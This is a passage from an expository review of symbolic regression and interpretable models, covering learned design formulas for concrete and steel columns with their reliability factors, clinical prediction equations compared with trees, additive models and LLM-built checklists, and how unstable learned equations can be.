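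They contrast it with a published formula for the energy stored in an elastic material as it deforms. The formula is the logarithm of a product of three powers, each with an exponential inside, and it has eleven fitted constants. Few people could picture its shape, but its role is clear because the theory of solids uses a function that relates deformation to stored energy. Knowing this role also lets an engineer check the formula. An undeformed material should store no energy, and the formula gives −0.005 in that case, which is close to zero.

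Kepler's laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, but Kepler did not know why they held. Newton derived them from his laws of motion and gravitation about 70 years later, and Rowan and Doostan argue that they became interpretable only then.

They therefore propose that a learned model is interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model derived from such principles. The stored-energy formula qualifies as an empirical part. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. An engineer can take classical thermodynamics as given, while a statistical physicist would derive it.

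Rowan and Doostan acknowledge that, under the definition, a truly new law would not count as interpretable when someone discovered it, because it could not be derived from anything more basic. They still see value in short equations, because a later theory is more likely to explain a short equation than a neural network.

### Is a dependable relation enough?

The unexplained term in the transport equation is explicit but reveals no mechanism. Many advocates of symbolic regression expect more from an explicit equation. Zech, in *From Data to Equations*, argues that symbolic regression can reveal underlying mechanisms because it finds explicit mathematical relationships. The unexplained term is a good reason to doubt this argument.

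Someone making a decision may need a dependable relation more than a mechanism. Astronomers could predict the positions of planets with Kepler's laws long before Newton explained why the laws held, and engineers could use the gas laws before anyone understood molecules. Rowan and Doostan limit their definition to scientists, and they treat safety and trust as questions about how people apply science.

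Design codes, the published rules for calculating how much load a structure may carry, also contain relations that engineers fitted to tests. One European formula for the shear strength of a concrete beam, which appears in *Eurocode Shear Design of Coarse Recycled Aggregate Concrete*, is

V = (0.18/γ) × k × (100ρf)^(1/3) × d × b,

where f is the concrete's strength, ρ is the proportion of steel, d and b are the beam's depth and width, k adjusts for size, and γ is a safety factor. The 0.18 comes from experiments. To extend the formula to concrete made with recycled rubble, the study kept its form and recalibrated γ.

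This reply is convincing for conditions that engineers have tested. Outside those conditions, knowing the mechanism matters more, because it can show where a relation stops holding. An engineer who knows that a steel beam will yield at 25 kN also knows not to trust a curve fitted to smaller forces beyond that point. An engineer who doesn't know the mechanism needs the range over which the formula is valid, evidence of how it behaves throughout that range, and the likely size of its errors.

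### Requiring the beam to keep bending

A shape constraint is a condition on how a formula's output may change with its inputs. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, added such constraints to the search itself. For the beam, an engineer could require that more force never means less movement:

du/dF = λ₁ − 2λ₂F ≥ 0 for every force from 0 to F_max.

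When λ₂ is positive, the slope is smallest at F_max, so the formula passes if λ₁ is at least 2λ₂F_max.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Range of force | Smallest slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 to 15 kN | 0.5 | passes |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 to 30 kN | −1.0 | fails |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0 to 30 kN | 0.2 | passes |
| 3.2 | 0.05 | 0 to 30 kN | 0.2 | passes |

The first two rows have the same equation, so a claim that a formula meets a constraint means little without the range.

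The smallest slope is harder to find for longer formulas. Kronberger and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. In the third row, F lies between 0 and 30, so 2λ₂F lies between 0 and 1.8, and the slope lies between 0.2 and 2. Every value in that range is positive, so the formula passes for every force between 0 and 30 kN.

Interval arithmetic can also reject a good formula, because it treats each appearance of a variable as a separate variable. Suppose the slope is 2 − 0.2F + 0.01F² and the force F ranges from 0 to 20 kN. The slope never falls below 1, but interval arithmetic returns a lower bound of −2 because it combines the value of 0.2F at 20 kN, which is 4, with the value of 0.01F² at 0 kN, which is 0. Splitting the range into 0–10, 10–15 and 15–20 kN raises the lower bounds to 0, 0 and 0.25, so the formula passes a check that the slope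 is never negative. Kronberger and colleagues suggest this kind of splitting as a future improvement.

A program can instead search for a counterexample. A force of 25 kN is one for the formula in the second row, because the slope there is −0.5. Kronberger and colleagues describe a system by Bladek and Krawiec (2019) that finds such points with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of mathematical conditions can be met. The system adds each counterexample to the training data, so later formulas have to fit it.

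*Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* (2020) reports that the solver in this approach is slow, handles only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and can wrongly pass or fail a formula. The paper's own method avoids the solver by checking the constraints at a fixed set of points, but it can miss violations between those points.

### What the constraints gain and cost

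Kronberger and colleagues tested their method on 19 known formulas from physics and engineering, each with and without noise, and on four sets of real measurements. They ran each algorithm 30 times per problem and checked every final formula at a million random points.

Without constraints, no algorithm produced formulas with the required shape in every run, and even a little noise made violations more likely. Adding constraints usually produced the required shape. The difference was clearest in data on the friction of metal plates, where experts expected friction to fall as pressure and temperature rose. Many unconstrained formulas went towards infinity at temperatures near zero, and a few fluctuated sharply with pressure even within the range of the data. The constrained formulas behaved much better outside that range.

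But the constrained formulas were often less accurate. The table shows the median squared error on test data as a percentage of the outcome's variance, so 7% corresponds to an R² of 0.93. Flow stress is the stress needed to keep a metal deforming, measured here by compressing hot aluminium.

| Method | Friction, no constraints | Friction, constraints | Flow stress, no constraints | Flow stress, constraints |
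|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 7.2 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 34.1 |
| Genetic programming with fitted constants | 5.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 26.0 |
| ITEA | 4.5 | 11.8 | invalid output | 68.2 |
| Constrained polynomial | – | 1.8 | – | 19.5 |

Constraints made ordinary genetic programming worse in 27 of the 42 tests and the version with fitted constants worse in 32. They also made both methods about five times slower. Polynomials were the most accurate of the constrained models, but some would need more than a thousand terms, so they are hardly readable.

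Kronberger and colleagues could not identify the main reason for the higher errors. Interval arithmetic may have rejected good formulas. Their genetic programming also gave the worst possible score to every formula that broke a constraint, which may have removed useful branches from the population too early.

The friction figures don't measure how constraints help outside the training region, which is their main benefit, because the test points came from inside it. An engineer who will use a formula only within that region may prefer the unconstrained version, provided it behaves sensibly there. An engineer who might need to go slightly outside it has more reason to accept the constrained version's higher error.

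Meeting a constraint doesn't make a formula accurate. A formula that gives the same friction at every temperature and pressure satisfies the constraint that friction must never rise, and some of the constrained runs returned such constants. The constraint must also be true, or the search will exclude the correct formula.

### A learned formula for the strength of a column

A study of steel tubes filled with concrete shows what else an engineer needs before using a learned formula. Megahed, Mahmoud and Abd-Rabou (2024), in *Circular rubber aggregate CFST stub columns under axial compression*, studied short round columns in which rubber from old tyres replaces some of the stone in the concrete. They collected 145 published tests and used PySR to find a formula for the load at which a column fails:

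P = A_s f_y + A_c f_c [0.9 − 0.81R + 1.3D/L + 0.83^(f_c) × (A_c f_c)^α], where α = 2f_c/f_y + 4.8t/D.

A_s and A_c are the cross-sectional areas of the steel and the concrete, and f_y and f_c are their strengths. R is the share of stone replaced by rubber, D is the column's diameter, L is its length, and t is the thickness of the tube.

Much of the equation makes sense to an engineer. The first term is the strength of the steel tube alone, and the bracket adjusts the strength of the concrete. More rubber or a greater length makes the column weaker.

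The last term in the bracket is harder to defend because it raises a force, A_c f_c, to a power. Its value therefore depends on the unit of force, which the printed formula doesn't specify. For a column 200 mm wide and 600 mm long, with a 2.5 mm tube, a steel strength of 240 MPa, a concrete strength of 20 MPa and no rubber, the formula predicts a failure load of 1,462 kN when A_c f_c is in newtons and 1,230 kN when it is in kilonewtons.

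In the newton version, raising the steel's strength from 240 to 300 MPa also lowers the predicted load from 1,462 to 1,450 kN, although stronger steel should not weaken a column. With the same change, the kilonewton version's prediction rises from 1,230 to 1,311 kN. Every input in this example is within the range of the tests, so checking the stated range alone would not reveal the problem, but checking a shape constraint on the steel's strength would.

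### Why average accuracy does not settle safety

Megahed and colleagues compared their formula with those in two design codes, the European Eurocode 4 and the American AISC 360, which were meant for columns with ordinary concrete. One column of the table shows each formula's average percentage error. The other two are calculated from the lognormal distributions they fitted to the ratio of measured to predicted strength.

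| Formula | Average error | Columns weaker than predicted | Columns that fail below 80% of the predicted load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned formula | 10% | 56% | 6% |
| Eurocode 4 | 16% | 43% | 8% |
| AISC 360 | 37% | 20% | 6% |

The learned formula is by far the most accurate, but it is no less likely than AISC 360 to badly overestimate a column's strength. Most of the AISC errors are underestimates, which waste material but don't endanger anyone. A formula that is right on average overestimates the strength of about half of all columns, so it isn't safe to load a column up to its predicted strength.

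Codes deal with this by adding a safety margin. In the American system, an engineer multiplies the predicted strength by a reduction factor φ, and the result must be at least 1.2 times the dead load (the permanent weight) plus 1.6 times the live load (people, furniture and so on). If the predicted strength is 1,000 kN and φ is 0.76, the column has a design strength of 760 kN. If the dead and live loads are equal, it may carry 271 kN of each, or 542 kN in total.

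To choose φ, engineers set a target for the reliability index β, which expresses the probability that the load exceeds the strength. A β of 3.0 means a probability of about 1 in 740, and a β of 3.8 about 1 in 14,000. Megahed and colleagues simulated columns with random variations in dimensions, materials, loads and prediction error to find the φ that met the target. They used a target of 3.0 for their formula and AISC 360, and 3.8 for Eurocode 4, which defines live loads differently.

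| Stone replaced by rubber | φ, learned formula | φ, Eurocode 4 | φ, AISC 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The factors fall as the share of rubber rises because rubber makes the concrete's strength less consistent. The assumed prediction error is the same in every row. Megahed and colleagues put the standard deviation of the strength at 15% of the average without rubber and 37% with 30% rubber. Measuring the formula's accuracy more carefully would not reveal this variation, because it is in the concrete that a builder will pour.

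There are good reasons to doubt these factors, but if they are right, the learned formula would save a lot of material. For a column without rubber whose true strength is 1,000 kN, the formula would typically give a design strength of about 770 kN, compared with about 480 kN under AISC 360.

Megahed and colleagues give their formula's error only for all 145 tests together, including those used to fit it. Errors on new columns are usually larger. For CatBoost, a machine-learning model they also tested, the scatter in the ratio of measured to predicted strength was 3.9% over all the data but 6.1% on columns it had not seen. They used the lower figure in the simulation and concluded that CatBoost's predictions needed no reduction for columns with up to 20% rubber.

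Most of the simulated columns were also outside the range that engineers had tested. The simulated diameters ran from 20 to 480 mm, while the tested columns were between 86 and 219 mm wide. Only 432 of the 5,760 simulated designs, or 7.5%, were within the tested range for every input. Megahed and colleagues warn that their models and reliability analysis may be inaccurate outside those ranges, but they averaged over all the designs to get their recommended factors. For the other 92.5%, the simulation assumes that the formula is as accurate as it was in the tests.

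The average β can also meet the target when some designs miss it. *Punching Shear Strength of FRP-Reinforced Concrete Slabs without Shear Reinforcements* found that the reliability of existing design formulas fell as slab size and concrete strength increased. Thai analysed three codes for concrete-filled steel columns and found that columns loaded through the centre were much more reliable than those loaded off-centre. An engineer needs to know the lowest β among the designs a formula is meant to cover, as well as the average.

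Other comparisons of learned formulas with design codes rely on accuracy. *Estimating the strength of bi-axially loaded track and channel cold formed composite* reports an accuracy of 94% for three learned formulas and 66% for two codes, and recommends the simplest of the three formulas. Those figures do not show how often the recommended formula overestimates strength, or by how much. *Axial compression behavior and design of perforated high-strength steel square hollow section* considers a design rule safe only if its reliability index, β, exceeds 2.5, the target in the American specification for cold-formed steel.

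An engineer also needs to check the stated range of each input. *Domain-Informed Genetic Superposition Programming* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues, 2025) models the shear strength of 213 concrete beams reinforced with steel fibres, and lists the tensile strength of the fibres as 2.17 to 7.11 MPa. Steel fibres are usually at least a hundred times stronger than that, so the figures probably describe some other quantity, such as the tensile strength of the concrete. An engineer who entered the real strength of a fibre would be far outside the range of the data and wouldn't know why.

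### Keeping the code's structure

Symbolic regression can also adjust an existing design code instead of replacing it. In *Symbolic regression for strength prediction of eccentrically loaded concrete-filled steel tubular columns*, Megahed (2025) criticises earlier learned formulas for inconsistent units and a lack of physical meaning. One formula Megahed surveys, for a column with an inner and an outer tube, includes the cosine of an expression that subtracts the inner tube's diameter in millimetres from the outer tube's thickness. The formula's average error was only 6.4%, even though changing the inner diameter by about 3 mm can flip that cosine from 1 to −1.

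Megahed kept Eurocode 4's method of balancing forces and bending moments, and used PySR only to find four correction factors. These adjust the column's stiffness, the contributions of steel and concrete to its strength under direct load, and the concrete's contribution to its strength in bending. Each factor may depend only on unitless ratios, such as length divided by depth, and the search penalises negative values.

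On 464 round columns, the adjusted method had an average error of 9.2%, compared with 13.4% for Eurocode 4 and 13.9% for AISC 360. On 313 rectangular columns, the errors were 7.4%, 11.7% and 11.0%. As in the rubber study, the learned formulas' errors were calculated partly on the data used to fit them. The round columns were 76 to 600 mm wide and up to 33 times as long as they were wide, a much broader range than in the rubber study.

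By Rowan and Doostan's definition, the correction factors should be interpretable, because they are empirical parts of a model based on mechanics. But one of them is hard to interpret as what it is supposed to be. For rectangular columns, the printed formula for effective stiffness is

0.87 × [steel stiffness + concrete stiffness × (0.49 + (L/3.4h)^0.8)],

where L is the column's length and h its depth. Eurocode 4 counts 54% of the concrete's full stiffness, because concrete cracks. At the average length in the data, about 13 times the depth, the learned formula counts roughly 300%. Concrete in a column cannot be three times as stiff as uncracked concrete. Either the exponent has lost a minus sign in print, which would bring the figure down to about 72%, or the factor is compensating for an error elsewhere in the method. An engineer can spot the problem because the formula is readable and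 "stiffness" has a known physical meaning. The average error of 7.4% gives no sign of it.

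## How accurate are symbolic models on patient data, and do other readable models do better?

Symbolic models are usually about as accurate as other readable models at predicting something that happened to a patient, and they sometimes use far fewer variables. Decision trees and additive models often do better when the target is a score that researchers computed from the model's own inputs. The clinical tests of Brush's splits and of Deng and colleagues' gates used such scores, so the rankings of models in those tests may not hold for deaths, infections or relapses.

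### Finding patients with resistant hypertension

Primary aldosteronism is a treatable hormone disorder that raises blood pressure, and doctors often miss it. Guidelines recommend testing for it when a patient's hypertension seems to resist treatment. In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to find these patients automatically from the health records of 1,200 people in one large health system. Reviewers decided who had resistant hypertension by reading each person's chart, so the labels reflect human judgement.

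Their program, FEAT, uses genetic programming to build a few features from the records and logistic regression to weight them. The table compares it with other methods on 300 patients whose records were not used to train it. About 24% of these patients had resistant hypertension, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.24. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

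| Model | Size | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT equation | 11 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression, selected variables | 130 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression, all variables | 331 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Decision tree | 67 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Random forest | 119,760 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The equation did as well as logistic regression at a small fraction of the size, while the single decision tree did no better than guessing. The random forest was clearly more accurate than all three. La Cava and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, citing a gap of 0.06 in AUPRC from cross-validation (repeated tests within the training data), but the gap on the final test was 0.12. For two simpler labels, any hypertension and hypertension with unexplained low potassium, equations of size 18 and 8 matched the random forest almost exactly.

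The equation for resistant hypertension adds six terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while on three or more blood pressure drugs | 1.33 |
| Average systolic pressure above 128.6 mmHg | 0.95 |
| Variation in the yearly number of visits while on two drugs | −0.52 |
| Median of at least 1.25 visits a year while on four or more drugs | 0.49 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | 0.42 |
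| Highest calcium above 10.1 mg/dL | 0.40 |

Five of the six are yes-or-no conditions in ordinary units, so a doctor can see which ones a patient meets. La Cava and colleagues suggest that future versions could round the cut-points to more familiar values, such as 130 mmHg.

The calcium term surprised La Cava and colleagues, so they investigated it. Patients with resistant hypertension had 4.4 times the odds of a high calcium reading, and high readings were more common in people who had taken thiazide diuretics or beta-blockers for longer. They suspect that the term identifies patients on intensive treatment, or with overactive parathyroid glands, whom a rule based on drugs and blood pressure would miss. A readable model lets researchers investigate in this way, but they were interpreting their own equation, and a busy doctor might learn less from it.

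The equation is clear partly because experts had already created input variables such as the number of visits while on three drugs. A search that started from raw prescriptions would have had to find these variables itself. Because the equation was kept short, it also wrongly flagged some patients with heart failure or chronic kidney disease, whom the larger logistic regression identified from their diagnosis codes or creatinine.

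La Cava and colleagues chose a decision threshold of 0.40 and estimated that the equation would have a sensitivity of 62% and a precision of 70% in primary care, assuming that 7.5% of patients have resistant hypertension. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag about 66, of whom 46 would have the condition, and miss another 29. If one in five people with resistant hypertension has primary aldosteronism, testing all 66 would find about nine cases of primary aldosteronism. La Cava and colleagues say the models need refinement and further validation before clinics use them.

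FEAT was also tested on 25 diagnosis tasks from an intensive-care database, with 35,621 patients for training and 6,281 for testing. Equations with at most ten features had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for logistic regression with ten variables and 0.72 with a hundred. A neural network about ten thousand times larger reached 0.77. Allowing FEAT a hundred features raised its average to 0.74, but an equation that long is hard to read.

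### Relearning two warning scores

Aldeia and colleagues tested Brush on a different kind of task. Given 77 variables for each of 10,000 emergency patients, it had to identify which patients would be high-risk on two existing warning scores, the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (CART) and a simplified Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). Both scores award points for bands of vital signs. About one patient in ten was high-risk on each score.

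Removing Brush's splits lowered its AUPRC from 0.95 to 0.88 on MEWS and from 0.99 to 0.78 on CART. An ordinary decision tree also reached 0.99 on CART, averaging 38 nodes to Brush's 74, and it beat Brush on MEWS. This is unsurprising, since points tables and decision trees are both sets of yes-or-no questions.

The ranking reversed when the target was mean arterial pressure, which Aldeia and colleagues calculated as one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. Brush reproduced it with an R² of 1.00 and about 13 nodes. Decision trees used more than 11,000 nodes and averaged an R² of 0.81, because a tree has to approximate a sloping line with thousands of small steps.

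Aldeia and colleagues print an example formula for each warning score, with 62 nodes for CART and 68 for MEWS. They chose these from preliminary runs with different settings and used test results to discard weaker candidates, so the AUPRCs of 0.92 and 0.96 are probably a little optimistic. They say the formulas capture the scores with only minor deviations. The true scores are known, so a reader can check where the formulas go wrong.

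The CART formula assigns a 73% risk to anyone who takes at least 21 breaths a minute, which is sometimes a false alarm. On CART itself, 21 to 23 breaths a minute add 8 points, and high risk starts at 12. A 40-year-old with 22 breaths a minute and otherwise normal readings is therefore not high-risk on CART, but the formula would flag them at a 50% threshold.

When a patient meets none of the formula's conditions, the formula uses oxygen saturation, which CART ignores. As printed, this branch applies the logistic function to −189.94 divided by the saturation. A patient at 98% gets a risk of about 13%, and a patient at 80%, who is dangerously short of oxygen, gets about 9%. Aldeia and colleagues suggest that the term may be an artefact. The term would not trigger a false alarm at a 50% threshold, but it ranks the sicker patient lower.

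The MEWS formula's cut-points of 111 for heart rate, 200 mmHg for systolic pressure and 38.5 °C for temperature match the true score exactly, so checking the cut-points would find no errors in them. But the formula treats any one of these readings as high-risk, while a temperature of 38.5 °C scores 2 points on MEWS, where high risk starts at 3. The formula would therefore classify a patient with a temperature of 38.5 °C, 12 breaths a minute and no other abnormal reading as high-risk, but MEWS would not. The formula also uses the number of recent hospital admissions, which is not part of MEWS.

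### Gated equations and their competitors

Deng and colleagues compared their gated equations with other symbolic regression programs on composite scores. The table shows the average R² on test data over ten runs. The program RILS-ROLS repeatedly makes small changes to a formula and refits its constants by least squares.

| Method | MIMIC-IV | eICU | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| RILS-ROLS | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
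| Operon | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| PySR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Hard gates | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Same program, no gates | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Soft gates | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| PS-Tree | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Adding hard gates to a program improved its results on two of the three datasets, but the best program without gates did much better than the gated one on all three. On MIMIC-IV, the gated equations left 18% of the variation in the score unexplained, compared with 5% for RILS-ROLS. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and argue that explicit cut-points compensate for it. The gated equations had the highest average on a small heart disease dataset, but they led Operon by only 0.49 to 0.47.

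They then divided patients into high and low risk and compared the gated equations with two readable models already in clinical research. AutoScore sorts each measurement into ranges, gives each range a whole number of points and adds them up. The other was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), with its separate curve for each variable. The gated equations have a different AUROC in each comparison:

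| Data | Gated equation, compared with AutoScore | AutoScore | Gated equation, compared with EBM | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.927 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.998 |
| eICU | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.515 | 1.000 |

Deng and colleagues say both comparisons used the same ten data splits and a budget of 30,000 evaluated formulas, so the gated results should agree, but they differ enough to change which method wins. On MIMIC-IV, the gated equations beat AutoScore if their AUROC is 0.927 and lose to it if it is 0.843. On eICU, they are either better than AutoScore or barely better than guessing. Until someone reruns the comparison, there is no good basis for ranking the two methods.

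It is also unclear whether the advantage over AutoScore is statistically significant. According to the results section, there is no significant difference at budgets of 100,000 evaluations or more, but according to the limitations section, the advantage is significant at budgets of up to 100,000.

In the eICU comparison with EBM, the gated equations had an accuracy of 0.896, and the average squared error of their predicted probabilities was 0.092. If 89.6% of patients were high-risk, a model that gave every patient a 90% risk would have the same accuracy and almost the same error. But a case study in the same paper puts the share of high-risk eICU patients at 59%. For NHANES, the accuracy figures imply a share of about 3%, while the case study gives 65%. The comparison and the case study may have used different labels under the same name.

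EBM beats the gated equations in every version of the figures. On NHANES, its AUROC was 0.996 against the equations' 0.709, and its AUPRC was 0.913 against their 0.134.

### Why composite scores favour flexible models

A composite score makes agreement with guidelines partly circular and exaggerates the advantage of flexible models. Suppose a score gives 2 points for a high lactate, 1 for low blood pressure and 1 for a high creatinine. An EBM can represent it exactly, with one step in each variable's curve. The label has no randomness and depends only on variables in the table, so a flexible model with enough data can get almost every patient right. Deng and colleagues give this as the reason for EBM's near-perfect results.

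Chance limits how accurately any model can predict real outcomes. If 100 patients each have a 30% risk of death and another 100 each have a 10% risk, even a model that gives every patient's exact risk can't identify which 30 of the first group or which 10 of the second will die. Its AUROC is only about 0.66. If a researcher instead labels everyone in the first group "high-risk" and everyone in the second "low-risk", the same model predicts those labels with an AUROC of 1.

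A short equation may therefore predict a composite score far less accurately than an EBM but predict deaths about as well. The reverse can also happen if the real outcome depends on complicated interactions that the score leaves out. A hospital can find out which model works better only by testing them on the outcome it wants to prevent.

### Survival and bloodstream infection

*Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (Rovito, 2025) tested equations for the time until a real event on five public datasets. The datasets cover liver disease, seriously ill hospital patients (the SUPPORT study), heart disease (the Framingham study), and breast cancer, for which survival and relapse were analyzed separately.

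The standard readable method for such data is the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

h(t) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate that everyone shares. Rovito replaced the variables x₁, x₂ and so on with small evolved formulas of up to seven nodes each. He searched for formulas that together predicted the order of events well while using few variables.

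The table gives the median c-index on test data over 50 random splits, first for models with exactly five variables and then for models with any number of variables. In one case the Cox procedure produced no five-variable model.

| Data | Tree, 5 variables | Cox, 5 variables | Equation, 5 variables | Cox, no limit | Equation, no limit | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.800 |
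| SUPPORT | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.649 | 0.662 |
| Framingham | 0.693 | – | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.750 |
| Breast cancer survival | 0.639 | 0.662 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.671 |
| Breast cancer relapse | 0.582 | 0.604 | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.621 |

When models were limited to five variables, the equations were the most accurate readable models on every dataset except SUPPORT. Accuracy with few variables matters when each measurement costs money or delays a decision. Without the limit, the ordinary Cox model scored within 0.006 of the equations on four datasets and higher on SUPPORT. The random forest's largest lead over the equations was 0.03, far smaller than EBM's lead on the composite scores.

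Few variables did not always mean an easy equation. One of the SUPPORT equations has only three:

0.176 log|x₁| + 0.06 log|3.428x₂₇ + 2.681x₄₁| − 0.053 log|log|x₂₇| + 0.268| − 1.195

The equation adds two different measurements inside a logarithm and takes the logarithm of a logarithm, so a doctor would struggle to see how a change in x₂₇ affects the result. Rovito does not interpret the variables and says only that such equations "stand a chance of being interpretable".

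The strongest result for symbolic regression on a real outcome comes from a smaller study, *Using interpretable machine learning to predict bloodstream infection and antimicrobial resistance* (Ferrari, Arina and colleagues, 2024). It used data from admission to intensive care at two London hospitals to predict which patients had a bloodstream infection. Laboratory cultures take two or three days, and doctors often start antibiotics before the results arrive. An equation with three variables had an AUROC of 0.79, while none of ten other methods exceeded 0.61.

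Such a large advantage needs checking. Only 132 of the 1,142 patients had an infection, so the test set contained about 26 infected patients. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the equation's AUROC is roughly 0.68 to 0.90. Ferrari and colleagues also report the equation with the highest AUROC among several candidates. It is unclear whether they used the test data to choose it, but if they did, the reported AUROC is too high.

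The data also seem to contain a serious error. The average white-cell count is 264 in infected patients and 15 in the others, with a standard deviation of 2,884 in the infected group. These figures are consistent with a single infected patient having an impossible entry of about 33,000. That entry could badly distort a logistic regression, but it should have little effect on the tree-based methods, which also performed poorly.

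The columns for the equation's results appear to be out of order, but the numbers are consistent with a sensitivity of 69% and a precision of 27%. At those rates, if 116 of 1,000 patients were infected, the equation would correctly flag 80 patients and wrongly flag 216. A flag might still help a doctor decide whom to watch closely, but the absence of one would be a weak reason to withhold antibiotics, because the equation would miss 36 infected patients.

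### Checklists from language-model agents

A checklist is simpler than any of these equations. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* that many readable models go unused because staff can't apply them at the bedside without a computer. Their system, AgentScore, produces short lists of yes-or-no rules worth one point each.

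A language model proposes rules, such as a limit on a measurement or on its change over time, from a description of the data and summary statistics. It never receives individual records. A program tests each rule on patients and rejects those that predict poorly or largely duplicate an earlier one. A second agent removes rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles a checklist, which the program scores so that the agent can revise it. The program also sets the number of points that counts as high risk by maximising sensitivity plus specificity, which does not account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

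Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested the system on eight tasks from MIMIC-IV and eICU, including predicting death, length of stay and the need for treatment. FasterRisk and RiskSLIM produce scores with whole-number weights, and Optimal Checklists selects one-point rules from a fixed list.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | 0.72 |
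| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | 0.62 |

AgentScore scored only 0.02 below the best of these methods. The testing steps were essential, since a language model that wrote checklists without them averaged 0.59. The comparison does not include a symbolic equation, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

One checklist predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It gives a point each for lung function at or below 50% of the expected value, lung function at or below 30%, a fall of at least 15% from the best value in five years, and a long course of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30% meets the first two rules and is therefore high-risk, which closely matches a threshold doctors already use. The checklist also identifies some patients whose lung function is better but declining quickly,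 which a single cut-point would miss.

Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four AgentScore checklists with FasterRisk scores, assuming both predicted equally well. They found the checklist easier to use at the bedside in 71% of comparisons and preferred to deploy it in 81%. Both were points systems, so the comparison does not show how the clinicians would have rated an equation.

### Matching the model to the decision

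A checklist or a small point score suits staff who must act quickly without a computer. They can see how many points a patient has and how many more would change the decision. Few people could work out a formula with a logarithm at the bedside, even a short one.

A decision tree suits decisions that follow distinct rules, especially when different groups of patients need different questions. It works poorly when risk depends on a smooth combination of measurements, as the attempt to reproduce mean arterial pressure showed. A single tree can also fail on real patient records, as it did for resistant hypertension.

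Additive curves work well when software calculates the risk and many variables affect it separately. A reviewer can examine the curve for blood pressure without thinking about age. Reviewing is harder if the model also includes effects for pairs of variables, because 15 variables form 105 pairs. The decision boundary still moves from patient to patient, so the software would have to display it.

An equation is most useful when a few measurements act together, for example as a ratio or a product, or when each extra measurement is expensive. A hospital can also easily copy it into a spreadsheet or records system. Before choosing an equation, developers should fit an ordinary logistic or Cox regression with the same variables. The regression is usually easier to explain, so it is preferable if the equation is no more accurate.

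Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC are often smaller than the uncertainty in the test, so it is then sensible to choose the model that is easier to use. A gap like the one for resistant hypertension, where the random forest's AUPRC was 0.90 and the equation's was 0.78, needs more thought. A hospital could set both models to flag the same number of patients and count how many more cases the random forest finds. This would show how many more cases the hospital would miss by choosing the equation so that its doctors can read the model.

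## Would another run or another hospital give the same equation?

Another run or another hospital would often give a different equation. Quite different formulas can fit the same patients almost equally well, so small chance differences in the search or the sample can change which one the program returns. Even when the formulas make nearly the same predictions, their cut-points can differ greatly.

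### Three formulas for the same patients

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a severity score, and its patients have lactates between 1 and 4 mmol/L. Three searches return these invented formulas:

- score = 8σ(0.5(lactate − 2)) − 2
- score = 8σ(0.5(lactate − 3)) − 1
- score = lactate

| Lactate, mmol/L | Gate at 2.0 | Gate at 3.0 | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
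| 3 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 5.62 | 6.39 | 8.00 |

Between 1 and 4 mmol/L, the formulas differ by at most about 0.15 points. If patients' true scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, an analyst would need about 2,800 patients to choose correctly between the two gated formulas 95% of the time. Yet an auditor comparing cut-points with a guideline value of 2.0 would pass one gated formula and fail the other, and would have no cut-point to check in the straight line.

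The formulas also give different scores for sicker patients. If the hospital intervenes at a score of 6, the straight line triggers treatment at a lactate of 6 mmol/L, the formula with a gate at 3.0 triggers it at 6.9 mmol/L, and the formula with a gate at 2.0 never triggers it because its score never reaches 6.

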